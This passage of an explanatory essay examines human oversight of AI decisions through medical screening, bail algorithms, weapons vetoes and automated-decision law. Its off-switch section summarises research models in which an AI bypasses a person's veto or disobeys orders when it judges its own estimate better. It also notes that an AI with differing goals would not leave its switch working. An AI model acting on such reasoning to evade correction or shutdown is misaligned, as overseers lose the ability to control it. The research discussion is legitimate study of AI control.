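The arbitrators did less badly than that suggests. Some of the cancers may not have been visible at the time. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so the arbitrators had reason to doubt it. They were also looking for a few hundred cancers in a group that included more than 8,000 healthy women, and they rejected many correct warnings from human readers too, as the table shows. Still, in the other 48 cases, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer and the arbitrators overruled the AI.

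One likely reason is that the arbitrators could compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, which the AI does not analyse. A suspicious area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. This extra knowledge should make people good tie-breakers, but here it may sometimes have led them to overrule a correct warning. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and most said they "somewhat trusted" it. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how earlier cases turned out, giving the AI access to previous images, and perhaps sending its most confident warnings straight to recall. That last change would take the decision away from the arbitrators in the cases where they are most likely to judge worse than the AI.

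In live use, people have accepted AI warnings at very different rates. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service in which people looked again at 1,345 cases that only the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, or 4%, and found 11 cancers. Most of these reviews took 30 seconds or less. They weren't necessarily careless, since an ordinary reading takes about a minute and three of the 11 cancers were found in the quick reviews. Nobody yet knows how many of the other 1,290 women had cancer, because follow-up is incomplete.

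*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI in Germany that objects only when a radiologist has called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls (24% of all the alerts shown) and 204 cancer diagnoses. The German AI raised its alert in fewer than 1% of screenings and the Scottish one in about 12%, which probably explains much of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the fact that radiologists chose when to use the AI, and estimated that it raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. So an AI can save lives by raising objections even if people reject many of the correct ones.

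The quality of the first opinion also affects the person who makes the final decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI that read the mammograms first was right 74.0% of the time, while radiologists who read them first were right 84.5% of the time. A second radiologist then made the final decision and was right 80.8% of the time after the AI and 85.0% after a colleague. The second radiologist corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but not enough to match the accuracy reached after a colleague's reading.

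Arbitration takes time, too. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, replacing a reader with the AI increased arbitrations by 142%. Warren and colleagues still estimate a 40% saving in reading time across the two centres, because the AI did half of the first-round readings. In November 2026 England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). To measure how often people wrongly dismiss the AI's warnings, researchers will have to follow the women those warnings were about.

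### When a person decides first and a machine settles the dispute

Major League Baseball adopted the reverse arrangement for its 2026 season. A human umpire still calls balls and strikes. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call immediately, without help from the dugout, and a camera-based system then makes the final decision on whether the ball passed through the strike zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one for that inning.

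The league had to define the strike zone in numbers before the machine could settle any calls. The zone is 17 inches wide, the width of home plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. People chose those numbers and could have chosen others. Once the numbers were set, calling a strike became a matter of measurement, which cameras do better than umpires.

The arrangement depends on players to spot umpires' mistakes. In the league's 2025 spring-training trial, players won about half of their challenges. Umpires call the great majority of pitches correctly, so the players were evidently good at picking out the wrong calls. A limit on challenges encourages them to save theirs for important calls that they are fairly sure are wrong.

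Without someone to spot the mistakes, this order wastes a good machine. Suppose two people who are each right 60% of the time decide every case independently, and an AI that is right 95% of the time settles only their disagreements. Both people are right in 36% of cases and they split in 48%, so overall accuracy is

0.36 + 0.48 × 0.95 = 81.6%

which is far below the 95% the AI would achieve alone. In the remaining 16% of cases the two people agree on the wrong answer and the AI never sees them.

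In 2006, the US Open began letting players challenge line calls, and a camera system settled the challenges. Once everyone accepted the cameras as the final word, there was less reason to have a person make the first call, which may be why this arrangement did not last in much of professional tennis. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025.

The disability agency could let an official decide each claim and give claimants the right to have the AI recheck a finding about income. A claimant knows what she earned, so she is well placed to notice a mistake. In baseball, a wrong call hurts one of the two teams and either can challenge it, but a claimant has no reason to challenge an error in her favour. A claimant who is ill or finds the forms confusing may not challenge an error against her either. To find those errors, the agency would have to run the AI on unchallenged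 claims too. The AI could recheck a disputed finding about hardship only if people had first defined hardship as precisely as the league defined the strike zone.

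## People as veto holders

A *veto holder* can stop a decision but can't choose what replaces it, so a veto is only as safe as what happens when the AI does nothing. If an official at the disability agency vetoes the cancellation of a benefit, the payments continue. If she vetoes an award, the claimant gets nothing, which may be worse than the mistake she was trying to prevent.

Vetoes also differ in how much they stop. The official might block a single cancellation letter, every cancellation that relies on one employer's payroll records, or the whole system. To block the right letter, she has to notice a mistake in a particular file. Even if she is bad at that, she may be good at deciding when to suspend a whole category, because she can learn from a sample checked by specialists that the category contains many mistakes. Switching off the whole system takes the least knowledge of individual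 claims, but it also stops every correct decision. Most members of Utah's medical board wanted the state to suspend the prescription pilot, but they could only ask, because only the state and the company had the power to end it.

The agency also needs a rule for what happens if the veto holder doesn't respond. While she is off sick, a system that needs her approval for each letter sends none, whereas one that sends letters unless she objects sends them all.

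### The off-switch game

A veto is worth little if the AI can get around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is.

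Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and she knows which. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better because her decision depends on something the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident. But if she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield only 2.

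Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate r, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.8 × (1 − r) × 10 + 0.2 × r × (−20) = 8 − 12r

which falls below 4 once r exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. A child that young couldn't tell whether something was wrong with the car's driving, so the car shouldn't offer the child a way to turn it off.

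The better an AI judges actions, the fewer human errors it should tolerate. If the chance that the action is good rises from 80% to 99%, acting at once yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1r, where r is the chance that the person is wrong. Waiting is better only if r is below about 2%. An AI that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses whenever the person wrongly stops it.

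People may do better than these figures suggest if they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means more erratic decisions. With a β of 5, she would wrongly stop the good action 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 2% of the time. Waiting would still yield about 7 in the original example.

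A designer could try to keep an AI deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the AI's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When disobedience would help

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person values. They proved that always obeying is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational, and that otherwise a robot that acts on its best estimate of her values does better. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

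This apparent case for taking the veto away from people once an AI knows them well assumes that the robot has a good model of what they care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of the relevant considerations out of the robot's model, it became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations made it more obedient. They warn that the benefit of letting a robot disobey can easily turn into a loss, and recommend that, for now, designers err on the side of obedience.

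An AI with a bad model of someone's values may be just as confident that she is wrong as an AI with a good one. As a partial check, Milli and colleagues suggest seeing whether a robot obeys her first order. A robot that uses one standard method of estimating her values should nearly always do so, so if it doesn't, its model is probably missing something.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

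The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

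| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This is because legacy code does little damage on the wrong version, and she would otherwise block it on version 1.0, where it works. So an AI can have a reason to bypass a person's veto even when it shares her goals exactly and she reasons perfectly.

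Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait for the person's decision without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. In some cases, informing the person better makes the AI defer less, and letting the two communicate a little can do the same. If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, though, she can have the final say without loss.

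Other researchers relaxed further assumptions, such as that the person's time has no value. In the first example, waiting for a person with perfect judgment gains 4, so the AI should stop asking if her time is worth more than that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and it uses rewards to learn when asking is worthwhile.

In the basic off-switch game, the AI's goal is the person's good, which can give it a reason to leave the switch alone. An AI whose goals differ from people's lacks that reason, and it may be the kind of AI they most want a veto over. To stop it, they would need a switch that works whatever the AI's incentives are.

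### What a veto is worth

Suppose that the switch does work. Whether people should use it on every action depends on how many bad actions they catch and how many good ones they block by mistake. The value of a veto per action is

(error rate × share caught × harm avoided) − (share of good actions × share wrongly blocked × value lost)

Say the veto holder catches 30% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones, and a good action is worth 1.

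| AI's error rate | Harm from a bad action | Harm avoided per action | Value lost per action | Net value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.003 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |

With a harm of 100, the veto lowers the total benefit once the AI's error rate falls below about one in 600. The person is as good at her job as before, but she has fewer bad actions to catch and still blocks 5% of the good ones. In the first and third rows, the AI would do about as much harm as good if nobody could stop it, so it is worth using only because of the veto.

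The harm from a mistake depends partly on whether people can undo it. If the agency could correct a wrong cancellation within a week, reducing the harm from 100 to 5, the veto would produce a net loss of about 0.03 per action even at a 1% error rate, and a quick appeal would probably be better. But a claimant who loses her home because the payments stopped can't easily get it back.

The formula leaves out the veto holder's time. When an action is rare, she can spend hours on each case without spending much time overall, and more time may help her catch more errors. She can't do that with thousands of actions a day, and someone who approves one correct action after another may stop looking closely. Vetoes therefore stay useful longest for actions that are rare, serious and irreversible.

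Even there, the veto's value depends on the share of bad actions the veto holder catches. That share may fall as AI improves, because the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot. If the veto holder in the third row caught 3% of bad actions instead of 30%, the veto would produce a net loss of 0.02 per action, despite the harm of 10,000.

A veto holder who can't tell good actions from bad ones will block both at the same rate. Her veto then helps only if the AI's average action does more harm than good, in which case switching the AI off would be better.

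### Bail judges and risk scores

Some of the best evidence on whether people block the decisions they should comes from courts. People in these studies could override an algorithm, which is a broader power than a veto because they could also choose the replacement. But the two powers are equivalent when a judge can only release or detain a defendant, because blocking one option means choosing the other.

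*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

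A defendant in jail has no chance to miss court, so it is hard to tell which overrides were mistakes. The court assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency, which let Angelova and colleagues estimate from the released defendants how the detained ones would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge did not look worse just for being lenient.

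On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

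These judges were supposed by law to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy is a fair test of their decisions. A sentencing judge may also consider what punishment someone deserves, so departing from a risk score isn't necessarily a mistake.

Other studies of criminal justice are less discouraging, though they don't show that overrides generally help. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. The court followed the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time, and having the tool made no significant difference to the court's errors. One analysis found that following the tool every time would have produced more errors than unaided decisions, so overriding it may have been sensible. But the trial evaluated only one judge, as *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) notes, so it is a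 weak guide to judges in general.

In Georgia, parole officers could give someone more or less supervision than an algorithm recommended. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 cases close to the scores at which the recommendation changed. Officers chose stricter supervision in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. Using the random assignment of officers, the researchers estimated that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and lighter ones had no significant effect.

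That could mean the officers knew which parolees needed more attention. But closer supervision might have reduced reoffending among other parolees too, in which case the officers may not have spotted anything the algorithm missed. The finding about lighter supervision is more useful to the department, which employed one of the two researchers, because it suggests that officers could save effort without increasing crime.

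### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test of whether people notice an algorithm's mistakes. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scores each report from 1 to 20 and flags the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, though a worker can decline with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

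Workers overrode 34% of all the tool's flags and 43% of its mistaken ones. That is better than chance, but they still investigated most of the cases it had flagged by mistake.

They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests the hotline workers had recognised real risk, and not just guessed the correct score.

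The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often contained the correct information. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Workers would also have been less likely to catch the fault if the records had been wrong. In a later analysis, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

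Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another child-protection agency. Teams of social workers could see a risk score for some families but not for others, and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group whose scores were visible, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They didn't simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest the score led them to pay more attention to custody, siblings and recent changes in the family.

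No group in the trial left decisions to the algorithm alone, since that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done alone and concluded that people with the score would probably have done better. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with a score directed more services to the children at highest risk, and the county received fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials show that a score can help people who keep their discretion, but they are weaker evidence that the discretion itself helps.

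These algorithms are simple compared with current AI. The hotline workers knew things that a score built from old records could not include, but they would have less of an advantage over an AI that listened to the call and read the whole file. People can also be worst at intervening when it matters most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

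### When the veto holder fears blame

Veto holders may also act to protect themselves. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges may find it less risky to release someone when they can point to a recommendation if things go wrong.

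Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal afterwards, and the misconduct rate hardly changed. The judges evidently responded to public scrutiny without becoming noticeably more accurate.

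At the disability agency, an official who is blamed for every wrong payment but never for a wrong refusal has a reason to veto awards and let cancellations through. If she could veto only cancellations, she could no longer block awards, but she might still let a doubtful cancellation through to avoid blame.

### Vetoes that do not depend on accuracy

Some vetoes are meant to stay however accurate AI becomes. Apart from legal rights to human review, the best-known examples concern weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

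The formula seems to favour a veto over nuclear launches, which are rare, grave and irreversible. Wrongly blocking a launch can also do serious harm if a country relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack, so the case for the veto depends on a mistaken launch being much worse than a mistaken failure to launch, which most people would accept.

There is also no good way to measure the AI's error rate. An agency can check 3,000 benefit decisions to show that serious errors are rarer than one in 1,000, but nobody can test a warning system on 3,000 real nuclear attacks. Simulations can include only the failures that their designers thought of. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. His decision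 shows that a person can use knowledge that the designers had not built into the system, though one success doesn't show how often people would catch such errors.

Rules for conventional weapons leave more room for automation. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, points out that the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't use that phrase. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the context. The Phalanx gun, which has defended warships since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. A missile flying just above the sea may leave two or three seconds to react, which is often too little time for a crew to approve each shot. The crew instead decides when to switch the gun on and off, so it has a veto over the system but not over individual shots.

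Saxton also describes drones in Ukraine that wait inside a defined area and strike whatever advances. They receive no signals after launch, so an enemy can't jam them and their operators can't call them back. People choose the area and set the rules beforehand, but they have no veto once the drones are in place.

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that "SI", the Trump administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, makes. Faisal's *Trump and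 Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him at greater length, including his statement that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

The first phrase would cover a decision about where to send a supply truck, but the second might leave out a small drone strike. A person can also be involved without having a veto. An officer who draws the boundary of a drone's target area is involved in the strikes that follow, even if nobody can stop them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

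Rival governments would find it hard to agree on a rule that required human control only until AI became accurate enough, because each would have to trust the other's tests. Requiring human control regardless of accuracy would avoid that dispute, but each government would still need a way to check that the other's weapons require human approval.

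## What automated-decision law requires of a human reviewer

Legal rights to human review are older than the AI systems they now apply to. In 1978 France barred officials and companies from judging a person's behaviour based solely on an automated profile, and in 1995 the European Union adopted a similar rule for all its members. At the time, legislators could assume that an official would judge a case better than a computer. But few of the rules mention accuracy, and some would still be useful if the official were the worse judge.

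### Which decisions count as automated

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as medical records.

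A company could try to escape the ban by having someone else make the final decision. The Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When the applicant asked how the scoring worked, SCHUFA answered only in general terms and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

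The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no one to answer her questions, because the lender doesn't have the information and the agency that has it would not count as making a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the applicant's score was low. The ruling depends on who really makes the decision, not on whether a bank's staff judge credit risk better than SCHUFA does. That matters to an applicant who wants answers, even if the score is very accurate.

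The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the system must also have evaluated something about the person. A system that works out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much, is making a decision in this sense, but a shop's payment terminal that rejects a type of card is not, because a person has already decided which cards to accept.

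The UK rules are also more permissive than the EU's. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the law blog Inside Privacy. An EU company must show that it fits an exception before it automates a significant decision, while a British company can usually go ahead if it lets people challenge the result. Strict limits remain in the UK for sensitive data.

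California's privacy regulations make a similar distinction. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not apply to public agencies.

### What the person affected can demand

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. As Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required the same three rights, along with a right to information about the decision, since 5 February 2026.

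People struggle to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit too poor. The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, and that providing a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

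In California, people can generally opt out of a business's use of automated technology to make significant decisions about them. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

A right to contest can be useful even if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. Suppose the disability agency's AI refuses 400 claims, 30 of them wrongly. An official who reviews refusals reverses 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the correct ones. If she reviewed all 400, she would correct 18 mistakes and make about 56 new ones. She would be correct on about 83% of the claims, compared with 92.5% for the AI.

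Now suppose she reviews only the refusals that claimants contest. Suppose also that half of the wrongly refused claimants contest, and a tenth of the correctly refused ones do.

| | Wrong refusals reviewed | Correct refusals reviewed | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews every refusal | 30 | 370 | 18 | about 56 |
| She reviews contested refusals | 15 | 37 | 9 | about 6 |

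The claimants have done much of the sorting for her by choosing whether to complain, though her judgment is no better than before. They may also tell her things that were not in the file, which would make her more accurate. The drawback is that 15 people who were wrongly refused never complained.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They added that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

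The ICO says the reviewer should assess the decision while she can still influence the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data behind the decision. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

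The reviewer should do this for every decision. Designing the system or entering data doesn't count as human involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because nobody is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. A calibration anchor therefore can't replace a human reviewer. If Utah's prescription pilot took place in Britain, its third phase would count as solely automated because doctors would check only a random sample of renewals. This would be so even if checking a sample carefully protected patients better than glancing at every renewal.

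The ICO's list does not require the reviewer to be more accurate than the system. An official who studies a file carefully and then replaces a correct decision with a wrong one still counts as meaningfully involved. The criteria test whether a person really made the decision, so an organisation could meet all of them and still make worse decisions than the AI would have made alone.

British employers do not seem to apply even these criteria consistently. An ICO report based on work with more than 30 employers found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The ICO's draft impact assessment from May 2026 also found evidence of inconsistency. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions may change before it is final. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, still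 listed the guidance as forthcoming.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

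That standard of independence is hard to meet. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may struggle to form her own view, given the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found. Organisations might have to hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a provisional decision, which would use up much of the time they hoped to save.

The committee also asked for new legislation. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to state when AI is in use. The government had two months to answer. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

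Under the shorter test in California's regulations, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who reads only the score would fail this test even if she understood the score well.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

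Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it assumes that people can sometimes tell when a system is going wrong. They can do this without being better than the system on average. A radiologist who reads scans less accurately than an AI might still notice that it has started flagging every patient from one scanner. But awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the model was sometimes wrong and still trusted it too much.

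In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer should be or how companies should comply. She expects many companies to give the job to people they have already employed, including former employees who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

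Crick mentions two academic works relevant to the purpose of these rules. In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and argued that they often rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues pointed out that, besides correcting errors, a person may be there to justify the decision, be accountable for it, slow the process down, or deal with the people it affects.

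Those other purposes call for different skills and different rules. An official who explains a refusal to a claimant needs to understand the reasons for it, but doesn't have to be better than the AI at finding them. Someone whose job is to slow down a hasty process hardly needs to be accurate, but she needs the power to delay it. Legislators seldom specify which purpose they intend, so an organisation may appoint a reviewer suited to one and find that the law required another.

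### When nobody really reviewed the case

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because employees on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed them. The court found that the human involvement in several of the dismissals was little more than a symbolic act. Article 22 therefore applied, and Uber had to give those drivers information about how the system had reached its decisions.

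The Dutch data protection authority later took up a separate complaint from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions and not telling drivers enough about them (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court ruling.

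Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying the deactivations "should first have been reviewed by a human". She did not argue that a person would have judged the drivers more accurately. A driver who loses her income without warning has reason to complain even if her ratings were low, and a review beforehand would at least have given her someone to talk to.

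Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, stresses that a company can't pass this duty to its software supplier. A contract can make the supplier responsible for testing and documentation, but the organisation that makes the decision must have its own person look at the output, even if it bought an accurate system from a reputable developer.

Hennis also suggests that reviewers should disagree with the system often enough to prove that they can. That would be a bad test for a very good system. If an AI is right in 99.5% of yes/no decisions, a reviewer who never made a mistake would overrule it once in 200 decisions. If a reviewer overruled it in 5% of them, at least nine in ten of those reversals would be wrong. A company worried about a fine could easily push its reviewers to overrule the system too often.

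A low override rate is still a reason for suspicion, because a reviewer who never opens the file would have a low rate too. Courts and regulators need some other way to tell whether a reviewer considered the case. The ICO recommends recording how a person was involved in each decision. The record could include what the reviewer read and why they agreed, but an organisation could produce convincing notes without any real thought behind them, especially now that AI can write them.

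### When the AI only advises

Article 22C's safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI's advice strongly influenced the result. A claimant therefore has fewer rights under that article if an official carefully reviews the case than if nobody reads it.

Huq argues that an older rule fills part of this gap. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools rather than carry out a plan to replace them. The council had little time to select pupils for the next school year, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the plan, but the courts ruled against him.

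Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock's question is the source of the *Tameside duty*, which requires public authorities to make reasonable inquiries before they decide.

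Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system as well as the claimant. The official would need some basis for believing that the system is reliable and suitable for the task. How much she must find out would depend on the law she is applying and how heavily she relies on the system.

The duty doesn't depend on officials being more accurate than AI. A good system would even make the duty easier to meet, because a public authority that had tested one properly could show why relying on it was reasonable. The disability agency could cite the 1,000 reopened claims, in which its AI agreed with the specialists more often than its officials had. But that evidence would support relying only on the version tested, and a high overall score wouldn't show that the system was suitable for deciding what counts as hardship.

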